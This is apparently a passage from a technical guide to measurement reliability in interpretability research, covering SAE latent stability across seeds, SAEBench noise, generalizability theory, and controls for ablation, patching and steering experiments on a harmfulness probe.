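| What changes | How to repeat the measurement | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
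| Prompts | Draw new requests, or reword the old ones | Average |
| Sampling seed | Let the model write its answers again | Average |
| Probe seed | Redraw the training examples and starting weights | Average |
| SAE seed | Train the SAE again from new starting weights | Average, if the latents can be matched |
| Token position | Read other tokens | Fix in advance, or average over several |
| Layer | Read neighbouring layers | Report separately |
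| Checkpoint | Read an earlier or later copy of the model | Report separately |

The last column follows a rule from *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026). If a result's description includes a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy" or "the reading at layer 18", researchers report each setting separately. If it doesn't, and the settings are interchangeable, they average over them. They should decide this before the analysis and keep settings separate when in doubt, because separating settings that agree only loses some statistical power, while averaging can hide a disagreement. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average, a 6.4-point lead for Qwen2-1.5B, doesn't describe either setting.

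How much a probe's results vary between repeated runs can depend on the data it is tested on. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using three random seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models, but when the probes were applied to a different dataset, it reached about 0.20 for two models. A team that plans to use its probe on new kinds of requests should therefore repeat the test on a different dataset as well as on familiar data.

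Small samples are especially risky. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) fits maps between models so that a tool built for one can work in another. With only 10 questions to fit on, one kind of map recovered an average of 14% of the tool's effect under one seed and 65% under another. The original run also used the first few prompts in a list for its small samples, and for a sentiment task these were all positive reviews. The results then did not improve steadily with more prompts, although they did under the other four seeds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) runs similar repetitions on circuits, using resampled data and reworded prompts.

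### Splitting the error by its source

Classical test theory puts every kind of error into one term, $E$. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and other psychologists set out in 1972, splits that term by source so researchers can see which source of error to reduce.

Suppose researchers measure how strongly each of many latents affects a model's output. They do this in several SAEs, whose latents they can match, and at several tokens per latent. The latent variance $v_L$ is how much latents differ in their average effect. The latent-by-dictionary variance $v_{LD}$ is how much these differences change from one SAE to another, for example because latent A matters more than latent B in one SAE and less in the next. The residual variance $v_e$ is everything else, including differences between tokens. The generalizability coefficient is

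$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_L}{v_L + v_{LD} + v_e/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens at which the researchers measure each latent in one SAE. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the latents' scores in one SAE and their scores in another.

With invented variances of 6 for latents, 2 for latent-by-dictionary and 8 for the residual, the researchers could compare three designs:

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
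|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens in one SAE | 6 / (6 + 2 + 8/4) | 0.60 |
| 16 tokens in one SAE | 6 / (6 + 2 + 8/16) | 0.71 |
| 4 tokens in each of 4 SAEs | 6 / (6 + 2/4 + 8/16) | 0.86 |

The last two designs take the same number of measurements, but spreading them over four SAEs works better because it also averages out the latent-by-dictionary term. With one SAE, the coefficient can't rise above 6/8, or 0.75, no matter how many tokens the researchers use.

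If one SAE scores every latent 3 points higher than another SAE does, the shift doesn't affect the coefficient, because the order of the latents stays the same. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls this kind of coefficient relative reliability. Absolute reliability includes such shifts in the error too. If they have a variance of 2, the coefficient for the first design falls from 0.60 to 6/12, or 0.50. Absolute reliability is the right measure for anyone who compares readings with a fixed cut-off, because a shift can push every reading over it.

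The safety team can do the same calculation with requests in place of latents and probe seeds in place of SAEs. When only one source of error matters, the calculation reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula. If one measurement has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $K$ measurements has reliability

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}.$$

Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes standards for interpretability research, gives the example of a score with a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts. Doubling the prompts should raise the reliability to 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. This works only if the error comes from the choice of prompts. If it comes from the probe seed, adding prompts will help very little.

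Unreliable readings also correlate less with other quantities. If the true correlation between two quantities is 0.6 and their measurements have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about $0.6\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or 0.38. The textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the same square root, so an estimated reliability close to zero can make the result far too large. Li and Ni applied the correction to two scores for how hard training images are to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes. The corrected correlation went beyond the possible limit of 1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They suggest correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the formula to keep the correction small.

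### The token where a latent is most active

To find out whether a latent matters, researchers often remove its contribution at one token and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. A latent is usually active at many tokens, and by convention they choose the one where it is most active. Noël pointed out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (August 2026) that this token depends on the SAE. Two SAEs can contain almost the same latent, but it may be most active at a different token in each. Researchers who compare the two SAEs are then comparing effects at different tokens.

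Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same random starting weights, so each numbered latent began as the same direction in all six. One SAE was a baseline, and each of the others changed one training choice. For example, one learned more slowly, another saw the data in a different order, and two kept their decoder directions close to where they started. For a given latent, two of these SAEs had their highest value at the same token in only 13.9% of cases, though this is about four times the 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where the latent was active. In six SAEs trained the same way on Gemma-3-1B, the agreement was 11.3%.

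Using more text lowers agreement. On Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because there were more tokens at which the highest value could occur. The small training budget of 12 million tokens per SAE doesn't explain the low agreement. Noël also matched latents by direction across six of Google's published Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on billions of tokens, and the top tokens agreed for only 30% to 48% of latents, depending on the pair of SAEs. Even among latents with nearly identical directions, agreement was 52% for one pair and 60% for another.

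Noël then measured the same latents twice, once at each SAE's own top tokens and once at tokens shared by all six SAEs.

| Model | Measure | Each SAE's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Latent-by-dictionary share of variance | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Generalizability coefficient | 0.738 | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Latent-by-dictionary share of variance | 11.9% | 2.4% |
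| Gemma-3-1B | Generalizability coefficient | 0.634 | 0.767 |

Most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs about a latent's importance therefore came from measuring it in different places. The higher coefficients aren't separate evidence, since they follow from the formula once $v_{LD}$ shrinks. The 0.0% means the disagreement was too small to detect. The method can produce a negative variance estimate, which researchers then replace with zero.

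The result covers only latents that were active in all six SAEs at shared tokens, which were 55% of those tested in one model and 35% in the other. The excluded latents tended to be the ones whose top tokens agreed least. The result also depends somewhat on how Noël chose the shared tokens. The main rule favoured tokens where all six SAEs had high values. Under a rule without that preference, the share stayed at 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B but rose from 2.4% to 6.3% on Gemma-3-1B, and the gain in the coefficient was no longer distinguishable from zero.

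Fixing the token doesn't make one token representative. In an earlier analysis of 200 latents, with each SAE at its own tokens, 16.9% of the variance lay between latents, 12.5% was latent-by-dictionary and 67.4% lay between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE. Six tokens per latent give a coefficient of 16.9/(16.9 + 12.5 + 67.4/6), or about 0.42. (Noël describes $n$ as the number of SAEs, but the published figure of 0.415 fits the formula only if $n$ is the number of tokens.) With one token per latent, the common practice, the same formula gives 0.17. Correcting for the token's position in the text or the activation's strength would not help much, because these two and the activation's rank together explained only 0.5% of the variation between tokens. It seems better to average over several tokens, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the SAE under test.

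Noël first concluded from the uncontrolled figures that causal importance is not a property of a latent, but withdrew the claim after the test with shared tokens.

### Noise in SAE benchmarks

Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE usually support it with scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited these tests. The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same published SAE, changing only the test's random seed, so that any spread in the scores was noise.

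| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy of latents' descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

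The last column says how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has $s\sqrt{2}$. With a precisely known $s$, the threshold would be 1.96 times that. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the wider $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.78:

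$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Averaging several runs per SAE reduces how far apart two SAEs' scores must be. Chanin's general formula gives a threshold of about $2.3s$ for three runs each and $1.5s$ for five, although the paper prints lower figures of 1.6 and 1.0. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, two single runs must differ by 0.083, while the score is only 0.094.

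This threshold covers only the noise of the test, and retraining an SAE adds more. Chanin trained four similar variants of one type of SAE from three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured basic properties such as reconstruction error. On nine scores, a different variant came first for each seed. Random picks among the four variants would produce at least that many.

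To find out whether the tests measure quality at all, Chanin used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them. The true quality of each SAE was the average similarity between its directions and the known features they best matched. Probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with this quality on tasks involving features that the SAEs had room to learn. Two tests did much worse:

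- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. With 10 latents removed, scores had a correlation of 0.65 with true quality, but with 500 it was −0.64, so better SAEs got lower scores. Even with 10, a perfect SAE built from the known features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.
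- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks that probes for other classes survive. With the usual 10 latents, its correlation with true quality was −0.03.

Chanin followed four SAEs during training on real activations. In all four, the scores for targeted probe perturbation with 50 or more latents fell while the reconstructions kept improving. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

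Even the steadier tests can miss a serious fault. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, so that every latent pointed the wrong way. The probing and description scores stayed the same because they depend only on when latents are active. A researcher who planned to steer a model with such latents could not detect the fault from these scores.

A steady average can also hide unsteady scores for single latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe about 250 latents and scored the descriptions in four ways. When they repeated this with different example texts from the same collection, the reliability of the scores was between −0.08 and 0.35. On three of the four measures, the ten best latents with one set of texts overlapped with the ten best with another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording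 the descriptions had much less effect, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.93 on two of the measures. Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 for description scores is consistent with this because it is for an average over 1,000 latents. Such an average may be enough to compare two SAEs, but a single score is a poor reason to select one latent for further work.

### Latents that do not recur

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained with a new random seed can learn a substantially different set of latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings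 gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The share of latents that met this standard was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M.

Training more SAEs reduces the number of latents unique to one SAE, but only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in each Pythia SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had clear meanings. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than those that keep a fixed number of the largest values.

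An SAE can score well on benchmarks long before more training data stops changing its latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens brought reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2% of the latents closely matched a latent in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A good benchmark score is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latents.

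Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents reappear by training 96 SAEs, each with different starting weights, on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the models and SAE sizes differ, and matching only decoder directions is a looser test.

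The unstable latents were not simply noise. As a group they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they covered in one run also fitted those of other runs well. To see how this can happen, take a four-dimensional space. One SAE might describe it with four arrows along the axes:

$$(1,0,0,0),\quad (0,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1,0),\quad (0,0,0,1).$$

Another might use four arrows that lie between the axes:

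$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

No vector in one set has a cosine similarity above ½ with any vector in the other, so no latent would count as recurring. But both sets span the same space, so the part of an activation that lies in that space has the same length whichever set a researcher uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features. Eighty pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly under every seed, but latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace can make latents unstable, but it doesn't show that crowding explains every unstable latent in a language model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts from theory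 that starting weights matter more for single directions within such a subspace than for the subspace itself.

Unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their being active less often. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatic descriptions could still score well in that case, so checking whether latents recur across seeds can reveal a failure that description scores do not.

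If the safety team finds a latent for harmful requests, it should train several more SAEs and look for the latent in each. If the latent recurs, the team can report how often. If only the surrounding subspace recurs, the team should measure activity in the subspace or fit a supervised direction, because the latent's value depends on an arbitrary choice of directions within the subspace.

A network's own coordinates are just as arbitrary when someone retrains the whole network. Li and Ni found that the reliability of single coordinates was 0.003 across image classifiers trained from different seeds. They then used half of the images to align one network's activations with another's by rotation, and reliability on the other half was 0.813.

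### What a report needs to state

Noël checked five papers that remove a single latent and report the size of the effect, including *Towards Monosemanticity*. Four didn't state which tokens they measured, and the fifth described one hand-picked token. None reported adjusting for how much of the activation the removal took away. Readers can't check or repeat choices that a paper doesn't report. Noël stresses that the researchers may have controlled for these things without writing it down, and an early draft of Noël's own paper also left out the choice of token.

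For the harmfulness probe, a report that others could repeat might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | Reason to state it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Exact name and version of the weights, and numerical precision | Another version may give different readings |
| Layer | Residual stream after block 18, chosen on training requests | The signal varies by layer, and choosing the best one on test data inflates the result |
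| Positions | Last token of the request, special tokens left out | Readings and effects vary greatly between tokens |
| Normalisation | Standard deviations from the mean of 2,000 published reference texts | Raw activations have no fixed unit |
| Seeds | 5 probe seeds and 4 wordings, with the spread for each | One run can't show how much the next would differ |
| Intervals | 95% bootstrap interval, resampling whole requests | Readers need to know which differences could be chance |
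| Control | Word-only classifier on the same requests | A high score may need nothing from inside the model |
| Discovery and test data | Lists of both, with no request in common | A direction chosen to fit some requests will look too good on them |
| Code | Scripts, settings and the individual readings | A written description leaves out small steps that change the numbers |

Some of these details can reverse a conclusion. Noël asked whether an SAE's most rarely active latents had more effect on the model than comparable latents in an untrained SAE. Their total effect was about 0.68 times as large, but their effect per unit of change to the activation was about 1.69 times as large. Both results were statistically significant. Including the special token at the start of each text changed the variance explained by a published SAE from 0.863 to −3.5, because the activation there is very large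 and the SAE reconstructs it badly.

A team should choose how to compute its confidence interval based on what it claims. To claim that its method works on language models in general, it should resample the models as well as the requests. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, resampling whole models gave intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs of models did.

Code matters because errors can occur between steps that each look correct. Noël fixed a fault in the program that selected latents, but the analysis kept reading the old files. It therefore compared two amounts of text using samples that shared only 7 of 240 latents, and the difference between the samples looked like an effect of adding text. Noël's program now stops a comparison if fewer than 80% of the latents match.

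Researchers have no agreed thresholds for how good these numbers must be. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* proposes a margin of more than 0.10 over a random or untrained control, along with either a reliability of at least 0.7 between two sets of prompts or a 95% interval no wider than 0.10. It justifies 0.7 by saying that noise exceeds signal below that level, but by the usual formula the two are equal at 0.5. A fixed margin of 0.10 also suits some scores better than others, since going from 0.50 to 0.60 is quite different from going from 0.89 to 0.99.

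The safety team can work out the reliability it needs from the differences it wants to act on. If readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.7, the error in each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. The readings for two requests must differ by about 1.5 before the team can be reasonably sure that the difference isn't measurement error. With a reliability of 0.9, a difference of about 0.9 is enough.

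## Testing whether the model uses what is read

A reading can be repeatable and outperform every control, yet still measure something that doesn't affect the model's behavior. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 inner activations and multiplies them by a matrix that outputs only 768 numbers, so differences along at least 2,304 dimensions of the inner space are lost. If the inner activations for harmful and harmless requests differ only along those dimensions, a probe on these activations can separate the requests perfectly, but the difference never reaches a later layer.

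How well a direction separates two classes is also a poor guide to its influence in practice. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how far apart the positive and negative examples lay for each of 50 behaviours, and how well steering worked. The distance between the examples explained 0.2% of the variation in steering success.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To test for influence, the safety team has to change the activation and let the rest of the model run. Let $\phi$ be the harmfulness direction and $h$ the activation at a token position chosen in advance. Suppose readings on the reference texts have a mean of $m = 40$ and a standard deviation of 5, and the reading for the request under test is 52.

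| Edit | New activation | Change in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $h - (\phi \cdot h)\,\phi$ | −52 |
| Mean ablation | $h - (\phi \cdot h - m)\,\phi$ | −12 |
| Patching from a request that reads 38 | $h + (\phi \cdot h_{\text{other}} - \phi \cdot h)\,\phi$ | −14 |
| Steering with strength $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha\phi$ | $\alpha$ |

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation's component along the direction. Zero ablation is drastic here because a reading of zero is 8 standard deviations below the mean. Patching tests whether the direction accounts for the difference in behaviour between two particular requests. Steering tests whether changing the reading can change behaviour, even on requests that lack the property.

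Zero-ablating an SAE latent means computing $h' = h - z_i d_i$, which leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If we instead replaced $h$ with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the measured effect would include the SAE's reconstruction errors.

### Dose and response

A single strength can't show whether behaviour follows the reading by degrees. The team should steer at several strengths in both directions, compare them with an unsteered baseline from the same run, and repeat everything with random directions of equal length. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

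| Strength, in standard deviations | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the margin for refusing | −1.8 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Largest change from 20 random directions, either way | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The margin rises at every step, but the response is proportional to the dose only between −2 and 2 standard deviations, at 0.5 per standard deviation. At 4 standard deviations, a proportional response would have been 2.0. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) scores such sweeps by the rank correlation between dose and response, which doesn't require the response to be proportional.

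An ordered response alone is weak evidence that the model uses what is read. In most language models, the output is a smooth function of the activation, so it is approximately linear over short distances, and small enough steps in almost any direction will produce an ordered response. The size of the effect relative to random directions matters more.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) made this comparison at 109 combinations of settings. Steering with difference-of-means directions produced an average gain of 0.124 on held-out data (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). The gain was close to zero for random directions of equal length and for directions fitted to shuffled labels. It was also close to zero for the hardest control to beat, directions scaled to disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

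Steering a model along a random direction can also change its output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from story events labelled SOCIAL. At the two highest of six strengths, a random direction lowered the rate of these events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, steering towards SOCIAL events at the highest strength raised their rate by 33.9 points, and steering away lowered it by 24.9. The study used only one random direction, so it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

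The answer format can also produce an effect or hide one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found an average standardised effect of 4.94 with the original answer encoding and none with the encoding reversed. A direction fitted on examples where "A" was usually the harmful choice, for instance, may partly push the model towards the letter A. Letters can't be the whole explanation, because the effect was about as large in two other answer formats. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering at very large strengths acted directly on the answer token. It flipped the decision in 78–99% of conditions, compared with 10–30% for a random direction of the same length. Averaging over both assignments of letters to answers would have cancelled this effect and produced an apparent null result.

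Very strong steering can also damage the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) swept ten positive and negative strengths, up to 1.37 times the typical length of the residual stream. One response fell back at the largest positive strength, which the paper attributes to ordinary degradation. The sweep also included a direction fitted by the same procedure on a different mix of contexts. For one class of trials, truthful answers stayed at zero at every strength along this direction.

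Steering along a direction can have a larger effect than steering along random ones, even if the direction isn't specific to its target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a stricter control, a vector built in the same way for a competing target, and scores every response for both targets. It reports that the vectors for competing ethical frameworks are interchangeable. For harmfulness, the safety team could build a rudeness vector and check whether the harmfulness vector affects refusals of polite harmful requests more than the rudeness vector does.

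### Intervention attribution

Running every intervention on every latent takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually score latents by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour, and intervene on those that score highest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines whether these scores can predict the effect of an intervention.

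Guo and colleagues open with an example in which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance method had selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation changed the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates the problem.

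The quantity they propose is the intervention attribution. Let $F$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let $\Delta(h)$ be the edit that the intervention makes to activation $h$. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ lists how fast $F$ rises as each entry of $h$ increases slightly. The attribution is the average over prompts of the edit times the gradient:

$$\text{attribution} = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big].$$

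If an ablation changes two entries by $(-2, 1)$ and the gradient there is $(0.3, 0.1)$, their dot product is $-0.6 + 0.1 = -0.5$. One backward pass per prompt, as in training, gives the gradient for all entries at once.

Observational scores can't in general determine the attribution, because natural prompts show the output only at the activations they produce. Suppose two prompts have activations $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and outputs 0 and 1. The functions $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 + 100x_2$ both fit perfectly, and any correlation, significance test or probe weight computed from these prompts is the same under both. But adding 1 to the second entry leaves the output of the first function unchanged and raises the output of the second by 100. The gradient distinguishes the two functions because it is computed from the model's weights.

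Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same answer and length, in groups of at most eleven. The differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, and more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length typically lay outside those dimensions. More varied prompts would reduce this problem, and the argument would not apply if natural activations varied in every direction.

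Even then, a probe's prediction could differ from the attribution. A linear probe predicts a change by multiplying its slope by the average change in the score it reads. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap has exactly three sources, each of which can occur alone:

| Source of the gap | Example | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved response | $x$ is −1 or 1, the output is $x^3$, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
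| Omitted variable | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the output is $x_2$, and the edit adds 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit and sensitivity vary together | $x$ is 0 or 2, the output is $x^2/4$, and the edit sets $x$ to 0 | −½ | −1 |

In the curved case, the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the omitted-variable case, the probe attributes the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$. This can easily happen with ablation, which removes a latent at every token, while many probes read only the last token. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, 29–37% of the selected latents had appreciable attribution even though the probe predicted almost no change, nearly always because the latent was never active at the last token.

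The third case arises because ablation removes more where the latent is more active, and the model may be more or less sensitive there. In this example, the edit is −2 where the gradient is 1, so the average product is −1, while the product of the averages is −½. Ablation lowers the average output by ½, so the probe happens to be right about the full effect. The attribution overstates the drop because it uses the slope at $x = 2$, and the slope flattens as $x$ falls to 0.

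The main experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. For the latents that the importance method selected, the attribution of a unit of steering was typically only 3–5% of the probe's slope. For another 380 latents, chosen for their large slopes, the attribution always had the same sign as the measured effect of small steering steps. Calculus nearly guarantees this agreement, since the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

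Ablations are a harder test because the researcher cannot control their size. Where ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient prediction had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe's prediction did in 17–35%. The probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the last token, and the comparison counts zero as wrong, so much of the probe's low score comes from zeros rather than predictions with the wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely predicted zero for this reason, but their predictions still differed in sign from the attribution for 16–54% of latents.

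Gradients predicted the size of effects less reliably. Their correlation with the measured ablation effects was 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 on the Gemma models. They also failed for large steering steps. With steps five times a latent's highest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for most of the selected latents.

In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. The advantage over sets chosen by the importance method was less certain, because its interval included zero when the researchers allowed for variation between tasks. Someone intervening on a model may also want something other than a large effect on one answer's probability. The safety team can use attribution to shortlist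 latents with little compute, but would then need to confirm the choice with actual ablations.

### Matching latents that do nothing

An SAE latent can point in its feature's direction yet never be active when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) looked for such latents in a toy model that represented 32 known features in 8 dimensions, 22 of them well. It compared a good SAE with a deliberately poor one. For each feature, it selected the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity and counted a value of at least 0.90 as a match. It then presented the feature alone, ablated the latent, and compared the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the other features' outputs. It called a latent causally inert if the latent was never active on 500 such inputs, since ablating an inactive latent removes nothing.

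The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 mark were inert, but that figure is 17 of all 22 pairs in the poor SAE, most of which had not passed. A rerun with tighter control of randomness found 3 inert latents among 18 matches in the poor SAE and 2 among 22 in the good one. These lower figures are the ones to use, but they are still troubling because both inert matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999.

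Those two arose because the toy model had stored two features at opposite ends of one axis, and the SAE had learned a single latent for the axis. Latents can't go below zero, so this one was active for the first feature but never for the second. Ablating it had no effect on the second feature, yet steering backwards along its direction raised that feature's output by about 310 times the average change elsewhere. A latent that is useless for monitoring a feature may therefore still be very effective for steering it.

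The audit also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2, with a looser matching threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts matched a latent, and one of those latents was never active on prompts about its concept. Seven matches are far too few to estimate how common the problem is. The toy results come from one training run per SAE and test features one at a time. They are also evidence about the SAE more than the model, since the model represented and used the features whose latents were inert. Before treating a failed ablation as evidence about a model, a team should check that the latent was active.

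### Unusual activations and compensation

An edit can also change behaviour through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural activations but influences behaviour under an intervention. Some edits that push activations outside their normal range are harmless because later layers ignore the directions they change, but others activate a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) stresses that these cases are hard to tell apart, because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Keeping the strength of an edit within the range of natural readings helps, but the edited activation can still combine ordinary values in a way that no input produces.

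Later layers can hide an effect by compensating for the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally dormant backup components became active when researchers ablated an earlier component. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the margin for refusing. If removing it makes a backup head add 2.5, the margin falls by only 0.5, and the first head looks almost irrelevant. The team can hold the later heads at their values from the original run, which shows the full direct effect of 3. This also blocks any real influence the first head has through those later heads, so it is best to report both figures.

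### The subspace-patching dispute

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can give exactly the expected output through the wrong pathway. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ by computing three inner values, $(x, 0, x)$, and multiplying them by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The first value follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

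Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third value entirely. The projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two values:

$$(1, 0, 1) \rightarrow (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5.$$

The output is 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third value. The activation along this direction varies because of the disconnected first value, but patching it changes the output through the dormant second value. No input produces the activation $(3, 2, 1)$.

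They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people, one of whom then gives something away. For instance, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model predicts that Mary receives it. The researchers trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP so that patching along it would have the same effect as swapping the names, and measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

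| What the patch replaced | Along the direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction can't influence the output, so removing it should have barely changed the patch's effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches gave similar results. After the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, training could still find a direction with a stronger effect.

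Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the test for disconnected parts is unsound. They applied it to the third value of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as faithful. Part of that direction also lies where the output weights cancel, and removing this part leaves only 20% of the effect, so a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. A faithful direction can therefore fail the test. They think such directions reflect how networks distribute information and that "illusion" is the wrong word.

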